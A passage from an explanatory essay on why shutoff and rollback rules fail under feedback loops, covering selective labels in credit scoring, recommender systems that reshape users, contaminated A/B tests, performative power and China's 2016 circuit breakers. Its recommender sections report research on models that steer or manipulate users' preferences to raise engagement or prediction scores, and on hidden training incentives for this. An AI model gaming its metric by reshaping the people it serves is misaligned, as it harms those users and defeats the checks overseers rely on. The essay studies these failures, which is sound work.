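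Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that hospitals set rollback criteria in advance and withdraw a new version when its clinical performance falls short, even if the judge's scores have gone up. Clinicians who do not know the judge's verdict would also review a random sample of the notes it passed. Every passed note would then have some chance of a human check, much as randomised follow-up gives every flagged patient some chance of receiving no appointment, to show what happens without one. Unlike randomised follow-up, the note review does not require any patient to go without care.

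## A credit model that sees repayment only from the people it approves

A lender never sees whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, whereas a hospital can find out whether a patient returned, whatever its model predicted. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are the outcomes a model learns to predict, and they are selective when decisions such as loan approvals determine which outcomes can be observed. Courts have the same problem, because nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have reoffended on bail.

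The lender in the opening section caused defaults by raising interest rates. The lender in this section charges every borrower the same rate and uses its model only to approve or refuse loans, which keeps the two problems separate.

### A bad retraining that leaves the default rate unchanged

Suppose the model approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants and 240 of them default, a rate of 4%. The lender's shutoff rule stops the model if the rate goes above 5%. After a faulty retraining, the model approves only 3,000 of the next 10,000 applicants, who are similar to the first group. Of the 3,000 approved, 120 default, which is still 4%.

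| Applicants | Number | Would default | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 3,000 | 120 | 4% |
| Only the old model approves | 3,000 | 120 | 4% |
| Both models refuse | 4,000 | 580 | 14.5% |

Of the 3,000 people who lose access to credit, 2,880 would have repaid. If a repaid loan earns the lender $500 and a default costs it $5,000, the new model cuts profit per 10,000 applicants from $1.68 million to $840,000. The shutoff rule does not fire because its data source contains only the top row of the table.

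The same rule can stop a better model. At these prices, the lender breaks even on a group of borrowers if about 9.1% of them default. Among the 4,000 applicants the old model refused, a third model might find a group of 2,000 with a default rate of 8.5%. Lending to them as well would add $65,000 in profit but raise the overall default rate to 5.1%, which would trigger a shutoff.

The lender would presumably notice that approvals had halved, and a second threshold on the approval rate would be easy to add, but it would miss some failures. If a faulty model replaces 500 applicants from the 4% group with 500 from the 14.5% group, approvals stay at 6,000 and the default rate rises only to 4.9%. Approvals can also fall when the model is working correctly, for example when a recession leaves more applicants unable to repay.

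### Estimating the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with reject inference, which uses the records of approved applicants to estimate whether refused ones would have repaid. A simple version fits a model to the approved loans, uses it to predict the outcomes of the refused applicants, and adds those predictions to the data. Like the hospital's weighting, this needs conditional exchangeability and positivity, and positivity often fails under a strict cut-off because no approved applicant resembles the refused ones. If the lender fills in the outcomes with the same faulty model that refused these applicants, the result is circular, because the completed data seem to confirm the model's own prediction that they would have defaulted.

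*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for uneven samples often fail here, even if no unrecorded factor influenced the decisions. For example, if a kind of applicant had no chance of approval, there are no repayment outcomes for inverse propensity weighting to weight. The paper proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which human experts consistently agree. That is reasonable if the experts are right when they agree, but it would hide any mistake that all the loan officers share.

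*The Selective Labels Problem* offers a method called contraction, which relies on differences in leniency between human decision-makers. For example, loan officers might receive similar mixes of applicants, with the most lenient officer approving 80% and a stricter one approving 60%. The lender takes the lenient officer's approved loans, whose outcomes it knows, and has the model remove the quarter it rates riskiest, which leaves 60% of that officer's applicants. It can then compare their default rate with the stricter officer's. The paper reports tests on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice, and the method works even if officers rely on information that nobody recorded. However, the lender can't use it on new loans once one model makes every decision, because there are no longer officers to compare.

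*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary by D'Amour (2025), describes the general difficulty that the evaluation data come from the decision system the new one is meant to improve. This partly helps a lender that retrains, because the old model approved people like the 3,000 whom the new one refuses. The lender can run the new model on old loans and find that 96% of the people it would now refuse repaid. This check is easy to run, and the lender should do it before using any retrained model. It doesn't cover people whom every earlier model refused, and it becomes less reliable as the old loans age.

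Credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from many lenders, can provide outcomes for refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, but these applicants may not be typical of everyone refused, because another lender chose them. Suppose the new model refuses 7,000 people. A competitor lends to 2,000 of them, of whom 5% default, while 12% of the other 5,000 would have defaulted. The bureau data then give a default rate of 5% for a group whose true rate is 10%. Using these data also assumes that the competitor's loans had similar terms, since a person may manage a small loan and default on a large one. If all lenders buy the same score, few refused applicants will get a loan anywhere, and the bureau will have few outcomes for them.

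### Approving refused applicants at random

A lender can avoid most of these assumptions by approving a random share of the people its model refuses and waiting to see who repays. This works like the randomised holdout in a hospital, and it puts both the lender's money and the borrowers' finances at risk.

For a true default rate p and n random approvals, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

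1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If 10% of refused applicants would default, 80 random approvals give a margin of about 6.6 percentage points. The estimate could easily be from 3.4% to 16.6%, so the lender could not tell whether the refused applicants are as safe as the approved ones, at 4%, or as risky as the people the old model refused, at 14.5%. About 864 random approvals would narrow the margin to 2 points, enough to rule out both rates.

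If each default loses $5,000 and each repaid loan earns $500, those 864 loans would lose about $432,000 on defaults and earn $389,000 on the rest, for a net loss of about $43,000. That is about a twentieth of the profit lost to the bad retraining on every 10,000 applicants. But the lender would have to run the test all the time to catch a bad retraining, and the test costs more when the model is working. Refused applicants default at 14.5% under the old model, so the same 864 loans would have a net loss of about $257,000, or 15% of the profit on 10,000 applicants. Making only 80 of these loans per batch would spread the cost, but the lender would then need 11 batches to reach 864.

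The average default rate among all refused applicants can also make mistaken refusals look right. The people the new model refuses have an average default rate of 10%, just above the break-even rate, but 3,000 of those 7,000 people would have been profitable customers. The lender could learn this sooner by sampling from the applicants on whom the old and new models disagree. If their default rate is 4%, estimating it to within 2 percentage points takes only about 369 loans, which would earn about $103,000 instead of losing money. To find good applicants whom both models refuse, the lender still has to sample from everyone it turns down.

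### Why a fixed cut-off can stay wrong

Retraining on approved loans may never correct a cut-off that is too strict. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, show this for lenders, courts and others whose decisions determine which outcomes exist. They measure a decision rule by its average value of

d(y − c),

where d is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, y is 1 for repayment and 0 for default, and c is the share of loans that must be repaid to break even. With c = 0.7, a repaid loan earns 0.3 and a default loses 0.7.

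In a lending example from Kilbertus and colleagues, a new bank knows applicants' FICO scores, the standard US credit scores, but not how those scores relate to repayment. It first lends only to applicants above some starting score, fits a model to the resulting loans, and then approves anyone whose predicted repayment probability is above 70%. The researchers simulated 10,000 applicants for each starting score from 500 to 800. Starting scores of 650 or more led to essentially useless decisions, and more data from the same starting score would not have helped. Lower starting scores could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

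A cautious bank might therefore begin with a low cut-off, which helped in the simulation. However, Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a rule learned this way can be worse than the best available one whenever the starting cut-off excludes people worth approving. They also consider repeated retraining, and call an update non-exploring if it never approves anyone the previous rule refused. Some learning methods change a rule only when it makes mistakes on the training data, so they change nothing if every approved borrower repays. If the bank starts with a rule stricter than the best one and every update is non-exploring, the rule can never become less strict, and it may settle at a point where it refuses good customers indefinitely.

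The proof does not cover every lender. A model that fits a smooth curve to approved loans may correctly extend it to people below the cut-off, and the simulation with lenient starting scores suggests this can work well. But a lender cannot tell from the approved loans whether the curve is right for people below the cut-off.

The lender can avoid this problem by giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. Kilbertus and colleagues call such a rule exploring, and with inverse propensity weighting, the lender can use the resulting data to estimate how any other rule would perform. The cost need not be large. If a lender approves everyone whom the best rule would approve and a fraction 1/n of everyone else, its profit approaches the best possible as n grows. In practice the lender doesn't know the best rule, so the paper proposes approving everyone whom the current model expects to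 be profitable, and others with a probability that falls as they look riskier but never reaches zero. As with the hospital's patients, very small probabilities make the weighted estimates noisy. The choice doesn't strictly have to be random. The lender could instead approve every hundredth applicant it would otherwise refuse, as long as nobody can arrange to be that applicant.

Kilbertus and colleagues also tested exploring rules on records of criminal offenders from Broward County, Florida, where the decision was whether to release someone and the outcome was a new arrest. Fixed cut-offs had a slight advantage at first. By round 100 of 200, the exploring rules had the better average result over the whole period, including the losses from their experiments. A lender that retrained every quarter would take 25 years to reach round 100, though larger batches would probably shorten this. The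 records were also incomplete in the way the researchers warn about, because courts had already decided whom to release.

In the lending simulation, the strictest starting scores produced models that approved Black and white applicants at almost equal rates but made useless decisions. A model that refuses nearly everyone has nearly equal approval rates, so a fairness threshold based only on the gap between groups would not shut it off.

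### Loans that change the borrowers

So far, the applicants have stayed the same whatever the lender decides. In reality, a loan changes the borrower's finances and credit score, which affects later applications. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a single round of this process. If ρ(x) is the probability that a person with score x repays, a loan changes that person's score by an average of

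Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where c₊ is the gain after repayment and c₋, a negative number, is the change after default. Adding up Δ(x) over the people who get loans and dividing by the size of the group gives the change in the group's average score.

Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150. A borrower's score then rises on average if their default risk is below 25%, while the lender breaks even at a risk of 9.1%. An example group has 300 people, 100 each with default risks of 5%, 20% and 60%.

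| Who gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| The 100 safest | +13.3 |
| The 200 safest | +16.7 |
| All 300 | −6.7 |

A lender that maximises profit approves only the 100 safest people. Lending to 200 would be better for the group, while lending to all 300 would harm it. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, as a lender approves more people in order of score, the group's average change in score follows a curve with a single peak or plateau. They also prove that a profit-maximising lender never lowers a group's average score, as long as any loan expected to be profitable also raises the borrower's score on average.

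Fairness rules can move the lender in either direction along this curve. Liu and colleagues study demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates in two groups, and equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. Either rule can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. The risk of harm is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the lender then loses less money by approving more people in that group than by refusing more people in the larger one. Equal opportunity can also lead a lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule. If the lender underestimates the group's ability to repay, it already lends the group too little, and both rules become more likely to help.

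Every metric that a shutoff rule monitors can look good while the group's finances get worse. Suppose the 300 people all get loans alongside 9,700 other borrowers who default at 4%. The overall default rate is 4.7%, below the 5% limit. If the lender also approves everyone in the larger group, the gap in approval rates is zero. Equal opportunity is even harder to monitor because it depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid, which a lender cannot know without something like random approvals.

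The change in applicants' credit scores may be a better metric than repayment. Many refused applicants have scores too, so selective labels affect this metric much less. If the lender approves some people at random, it can compare their scores a year later with those of similar people it refused. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) builds limits on such delayed effects into training, so that the model has to be as accurate as possible within those limits. This requires measurements of how the current model's decisions affected people, which take time to collect.

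Liu and colleagues also ran simulations based on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, and the results were consistent with the theory. The simulations relied on the assumed gains and losses and did not measure how real borrowers' scores responded to loans. The model also assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average, and it covers only one round. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that over longer periods, changes in the economy may matter more than the lender's decisions.

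Applicants may also change their records before they apply, as in the earlier example of Goodhart's law. If a model rewards low credit card balances, some people will pay off their cards just before applying and borrow again afterwards. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this harder to fix than the effect of high interest on defaults, which a lender could in principle handle by predicting default separately for each interest rate. The lender can still see the resulting mistakes despite selective labels, because the people who succeed get loans and any defaults are recorded, but the alarm comes only after the loans go bad. Not every adjustment is gaming, since someone who pays off a card and keeps the balance low has become a safer borrower.

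### Supervision in the EU and the United States

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce this risk "as far as possible" and take measures against any loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats these loops as one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

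The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives as examples scores for consumer credit and mortgages, including scores that a credit agency sells to other companies. A system that only monitors a lender's exposure after it has granted credit is not high-risk under this heading. The rules for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date.

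Article 15(4) fits a credit model that learns continuously from the loans it approves. It is less clear whether the article covers a lender that replaces a fixed model once a year, though the loop works the same way. A fixed model also leaves the lender without outcomes for refused applicants, so its shutoff readings have the same gap. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but it sets no threshold for using them and does not require random approvals. Developers must also state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and a figure based only on approved loans could be falsely reassuring.

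US bank supervisors take a looser approach. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other federal agencies on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what happened, and says that persistent deviations beyond the bank's own performance thresholds may call for adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. For a credit model, a bank can make that comparison only where it made a loan. It could follow the guidance closely and still miss the bad retraining, because the default rate among approved borrowers stayed within its permitted range.

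The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance covers conventional credit models but excludes generative AI and AI agents. On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including the kinds the new guidance excludes.

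## A recommender that changes the users it is measured on

A recommender is software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees. Like the lender, a platform has no outcome data for items its model doesn't show, because users can't click on a post they never see. Most people apply for a loan only once every few years, but a platform's users may come back every day. What they saw yesterday can change what they want today, whom they follow and whether they return.

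### From ranking to clicks and back

On a typical video platform, the loop runs as follows:

1. The recommender predicts how likely a user is to click on each video and ranks the videos accordingly.
2. The user looks at the first few and never sees most of the others.
3. The user clicks on some of them, partly out of interest and partly because they were at the top.
4. The platform retrains the recommender on those clicks.
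5. The platform also uses the clicks to calculate its health metric, and withdraws the recommender if the click rate falls too far.

Steps 4 and 5 use the same clicks, so anything that makes users click more raises the reading, whether or not it is good for them.

The loop can also distort the recommender's estimates of what users like. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) compares two toy film recommenders, one that recommends films at random and one that relies on what it has inferred so far. The second wrongly infers that two users have the same tastes and recommends increasingly similar films to them.

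Users' behaviour can become more alike even if their tastes stay the same. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user chose one item, based on its appeal and its place in the ranking. A user would choose the tenth-ranked item over the top-ranked one only if it was more than about six times as appealing. The study compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knew everyone's true tastes, training each either once, after 50 steps, or at every step after the first ten.

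Each user was paired with the most similar other user, and their similarity was measured as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. When the recommenders were trained only once, users briefly became more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, all four common recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in how much users valued their choices. Users who got less value from the recommendations generally became more like the user they were paired with.

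*Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out a weakness in this measure. Chaney and colleagues paired users according to the recommender's estimate of their tastes, which changes with every retraining. Another reasonable definition gave very different results in nearly the same simulation. Randomly paired users also became more alike under all four recommenders, which gives the original finding some independent support. But a platform using similarity in a shutoff rule would need a definition that did not depend on the recommender.

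Chaney and colleagues also warn that tests on old logs favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the logs. A platform that uses such tests to choose its backup version may choose one with the same faults.

### When tastes change too

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study users whose tastes do change. For example, a user's interest in an item might rise slightly after they click on it and fall slightly if they see it but ignore it. The process is degenerate if interests eventually move arbitrarily far from where they started. The conditions for this are mild when a user sees an item repeatedly. Roughly, interest above some level must always have a chance of rising, and interest below that level must always have a chance of falling. If, in addition, no single change exceeds a set amount and extreme interest keeps drifting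 outwards at some minimum average rate, the interest does not come back.

The researchers simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. At the upper end of the starting range, the user had a 73% chance of clicking on an item. In the simulation's largest setting for changes in interest, each click raised interest by 0.01 and each refusal lowered it by 0.01. From that 73%, 500 showings at this setting bring the average click rate to about 99%. A click-based health metric would show this as a large improvement.

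More accurate recommenders made the problem worse. Those that knew the user's interests, or how fast each item would change those interests, drove them to extremes faster than two standard methods that had to learn from clicks. Random recommendations did so most slowly, but they still changed interests, so users who see random items are not an unaffected comparison group. Jiang and colleagues found that the best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to add new items at a steady rate, so that the user doesn't see any one item indefinitely. Their results depend on assumptions about how interest changes, and they note that a platform cannot observe interest directly.

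### Hidden incentives

These recommenders changed their users without planning to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how a training method can come to favour such changes. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. If a platform scores a recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, the recommender can improve its score by steering users, that is, by making them easier to predict.

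Ordinary training usually does not lead a recommender to steer its users, because each update depends only on the current error and the benefit of changing a user comes later. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to steer hidden. Adding a second layer of selection over a longer period can reveal it. They used population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A copy that has made its own future data easier scores better and is more likely to be kept.

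They tested this in two simple settings. In the first, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other less variable at the next step, which reduces later errors. In the second, a model plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. The training objective counts only the current reward, so the model should learn not to cooperate.

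Ordinary training almost always gave the intended result. With population-based training and large populations, models often cooperated, meaning they sacrificed current performance for later gains, although the objective had not changed. Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, also produced cooperation without population-based training, 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The model usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to be cooperating when the rewards of earlier cooperation arrived.

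The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any change a model makes benefits another model. In the simple tests, this mostly reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary training.

It did not work well in a more realistic test, a simulated news service. There, seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users sooner. The extra change appeared only in models with more than 60% accuracy, so a trial with a weak prototype could have missed it. A platform that tries several versions for a month and keeps the one with the best metric adds a similar layer of selection, even if each version is trained only to predict the next click.

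### Estimating the change before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking before launch how a new recommender would change users' preferences. The platform uses past logs to train a model of how preferences change, assuming a rule for how preferences lead to choices. It then simulates the new recommender's effect on users, one choice at a time.

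People's preferences also change for good reasons, so the researchers need a baseline to compare the changes with. They use two, the preferences users started with and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random items. They then calculate how much the items users chose under the new recommender would have appealed to them given each set of preferences. The table gives average totals for simulated users.

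| Recommender | Appeal under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender, trained to maximise engagement over a whole series of choices, did best on current preferences. A platform that tracks only engagement would therefore prefer it. But its users ended up choosing things that had, on average, slightly negative value by their original preferences. Adding the other two measures to the training objective largely prevented this but cut engagement by about 30%.

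These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which no real platform knows. When the researchers estimated preferences from logs instead, the recommenders ranked in the same order but their scores changed. One version of the long-term recommender had a true sum of 3.36 and an estimated sum of 7.17, so a rule that rejected anything below 5 would have approved it based on the estimate. The method is therefore more useful for comparing recommenders than for setting a fixed threshold. It is also untested on real users, and the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation.

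### Evidence from real feeds

Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, show that ranking affects real people in ways that engagement figures can miss. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 US users in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about each tweet.

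The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made users feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Overall, users wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones (0.06), but they were less keen to see the ranked political tweets (0.18). Twitter's tests had found that the ranked feed increased time spent on the platform, so a shutoff rule based on that metric would not have been triggered.

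In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 participants install a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving such posts down for some participants and adding more of them for others. Each treated group had its own control group.

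Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Reducing hostile posts raised warmth by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and adding them lowered it by 2.48 (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in US polarisation. Neither treatment significantly changed visits, time spent, reposts or likes, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. The sample was too small to rule out slight changes in engagement, but a threshold on engagement would probably not have detected either treatment.

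In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X (4,965 of them, according to Nature Asia) to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative, but had no detectable effect on party allegiance. Switching the other way did not reverse the shift in opinions. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching to the chronological feed. A shutoff can therefore restore the old ranking without restoring users' earlier opinions or the accounts they followed.

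This persistence also affects comparisons with a chronological feed. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, that feed shows the accounts a user follows, and the ranking algorithm has influenced whom the user follows. The persistence may also explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found little political effect when they switched the algorithm off.

### How an A/B test can miss the harm

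Platforms often use A/B tests to check for harmful updates. They give the new version to a random group of users, keep a control group on the old version, and compare the two. Besides the metric they hope to improve, they track guardrail metrics, such as complaints or the number of people who leave. With automatic rollback, software restores the old version if a guardrail metric is worse than in the control group by more than a set limit.

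Like the lender's randomised holdout, the control group lets the platform account for outside events. But the comparison is reliable only if the new version doesn't affect the control group, and on a social platform it often does. Writers produce more of what the new version promotes, and their posts reach both groups. Users in the test group share posts with friends in the control group. If the platform retrains both versions on everyone's clicks, clicks from the new version's users also change the old version.

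Suppose the guardrail metric is hostility towards political opponents, which the platform measures in a weekly survey on a scale from 0 to 100. The limit is 2 points, and both groups start at an average of 40. The new version raises the test group to 43, and the shared posts raise the control group to 42. The true harm is 3 points, but the measured difference is 43 − 42 = 1 point, so rollback never happens. In general, the measured difference is h − s, where h is the true harm to the test group and s is the shift the new version causes in the control group.

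As with the readmission model, more data does not correct the error. With 100,000 users in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is only about 0.09 points, but the average reading is still 1 point. Contamination can also cause a false alarm. If the true harm is 1 point but the most aggressive users turn their attention to the test group, hostility in the control group might fall by 2 points. The measured harm would then be 3 points, triggering a rollback of a version that was within the limit.

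Even a clean test may not predict what happens after a full launch. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a navigation company that tries new route predictions on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing them to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers' behaviour confirms the predictions while the wider population's contradicts them. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the resulting error and find a trade-off between changing people's behaviour and learning reliably from the data.

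### Cleaner comparisons and their limits

A long-term randomised holdout can reveal slow effects that a two-week test misses, but the people in it still see posts from users outside the holdout. This may affect the results more than in a short test, because nearly everyone else is using the new version. The platform also has to keep track of people who leave. If 100 of 1,000 users become unhappy and half of them quit, the unhappy share of those remaining is 50 of 950, or 5.3%, rather than 10%. The platform therefore needs to compare everyone it originally assigned to each group, which may mean contacting people who no longer use its service.

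Randomising whole clusters, such as cities or groups of friends, keeps more of the spillover inside the test group. If the control clusters stay at 40 in the example, the test reads the full 3 points. The disadvantage is that people in the same cluster tend to resemble one another, so each additional person provides less information. With clusters of m people and a correlation of ρ between members of a cluster, the variance grows by a factor of

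1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 100 clusters of 2,000 people and a correlation of 0.01, clustering multiplies the variance by about 21. This raises the standard error from 0.09 to 0.41, so a reading of 3 points has a margin of error of about 0.8 either way. Such a reading still shows that the harm exceeds 2 points, but a true harm of 2.5 would often give an unclear result. Effects also spread between clusters, since a popular account can have followers in all of them. If this shifts the control clusters by 1 point, the average reading falls from 3 to 2.

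The platform could instead compare the test group with a baseline frozen before launch. In the example, that gives 43 − 40 = 3, however much the control group has changed. But as with the lender's baseline in a recession, the comparison also picks up outside changes, so an election that raises everyone's hostility by 2 points would raise the reading to 5. A large gap between this reading and the A/B test's is a reason to investigate, but it does not show whether contamination or the election caused the gap. The baseline also includes any harm done by earlier recommenders.

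Surveys outside the platform's logs can measure harms that do not show up in click data. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared three feeds: one based on engagement, one in chronological order and one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. Researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people still enjoyed using the platform.

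Surveys can be too imprecise for a tight threshold. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the estimate from the 727 people in the reduced-exposure part had a margin of error of about 2 degrees. Narrowing it to half a degree would take about 11,000 people. Surveys also still need a comparison group that the recommender has not influenced, and users whose tastes have changed may sincerely say they are satisfied.

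Ranking posts by survey answers creates further problems, including the one Goodhart's law describes. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry. But hostility fell mainly because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents remained about as common. The feed would still have improved when measured against a threshold on total hostility.

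### Performative power

These remedies matter most when a platform can change its users a great deal. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this ability in *Performative Power* (2022). For each change f that a platform could make, the measure compares a user's data now, z(u), with what the data would be after the change, z_f(u). Performative power is the largest average difference that any available change could produce:

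P = max over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here dist is a chosen measure of distance, such as degrees of warmth or hours spent on the platform, and E is the expected value. Fybish and Susnjak explain that a firm with high performative power can steer people towards outcomes that are more profitable for it.

The definition concerns what a platform could do, so a platform can have a lot of power without ever having used it. That power also depends on what the platform is trying to measure. For example, a video service might have great power over which videos people watch tonight but very little over how they vote.

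Experiments can establish a minimum for a recommender's power over a metric. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, adding hostile posts lowered average warmth by about 2.5 degrees, so individuals moved by at least that much on average. If that estimate is right, X's power over warmth is at least 2.5 degrees, since X could reorder feeds in the same way. Ranking alone could then exceed a guardrail limit of 2 degrees, and a control group exposed to some of the same posts could shift by a large part of that limit. Finding the maximum would require testing the ranking that changes users most, and for a metric like hostility that experiment would be harmful.

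## Stock market circuit breakers, where traders react to the threshold

Stock traders know exactly how far prices must fall before an exchange halts trading, and they may lose money if they still hold shares when it does. Their reaction to the threshold can move the index that the rule monitors. A recommender's users react instead to the posts they see, and few of them know what limits the platform has set on its guardrail metrics.

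A circuit breaker is a shutoff rule that halts trading when prices move too far. The halt is meant to give investors time to gather information instead of trading in a panic. US exchanges adopted a market-wide version in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell by more than 20% in one day. Most other major markets followed, though China's version lasted four trading days.

### Two days in January 2016

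China's rule used the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A move of 5% from the previous day's close halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (2015) reported that the exchanges had first proposed a 30-minute halt and shortened it because investors found it too long. The exchanges kept a stricter rule for the end of the day, when a 5% move at or after 14:45 also closed the market.

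The rule first applied on Monday 4 January 2016. The times below come mainly from HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), a series of notices from the company that runs Hong Kong's stock exchange.

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading halts | 13:12 | 09:42 |
| Trading resumes | 13:27 | 09:57 |
| Index down 7%, market closes | about 13:34 | about 09:58 |

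On 4 January, the index was about 4% down for most of the morning, according to a UBS analysis published by the financial site cnyes (2016). After the halt, it fell from 5% down to 7% down in only six or seven minutes. About 11% of the day's trading in the index's stocks took place in those last minutes. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors hurrying to sell before the second threshold locked them in for the rest of the day.

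The next morning, the China Securities Regulatory Commission defended the rule in a statement printed by Science and Technology Daily (2016), saying that the halt had helped to calm the market and that investors needed time to adapt. Two days later, the market closed after about 15 minutes of actual trading. Tang (2016) reports that the index overshot both thresholds, falling 5.38% by the first halt and 7.21% by the second, because trades continued while computers calculated the index and stopped the market.

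That night the regulator suspended the rule. Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying that the circuit breaker was "not the main reason for the market slump" but had done more harm than good. In the statement, as translated in Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, he blamed a "magnet effect" that led investors to sell as the index approached the thresholds.

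Shanghai's main index rose about 2% the next day, but this doesn't show that the circuit breaker had caused the fall. The yuan had dropped to a five-year low, and a ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire. The regulator replaced the ban with new limits on the same day that it suspended the circuit breaker, so either decision could have reassured investors. The speed of the fall between 5% and 7% is stronger evidence. If prices typically move 3% in a four-hour trading day, they move about half a percentage point in seven minutes. Even allowing for the news and orders that built up during the halt, a two-point fall was unusually fast.

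### How a threshold can attract prices

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, gave an early theoretical account of the magnet effect:

1. The index falls towards the threshold.
2. Investors who had planned to sell later worry that a halt will stop them, so they sell now.
3. Their sales push the index closer to the threshold.
4. A halt becomes more likely, which gives other investors a reason to sell early.

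These investors need not have panicked or received bad news about a company. Subrahmanyam also considers a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller one. Some traders move to the smaller market, which makes prices steadier in the main one and less steady in the smaller one. A regulator that monitored only the main market could mistake this for an improvement.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive a magnet effect from the way investors share risk. Their model has two investors who disagree about how much a stock will pay at the end of the day. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more of it. While the market is open, the price S satisfies

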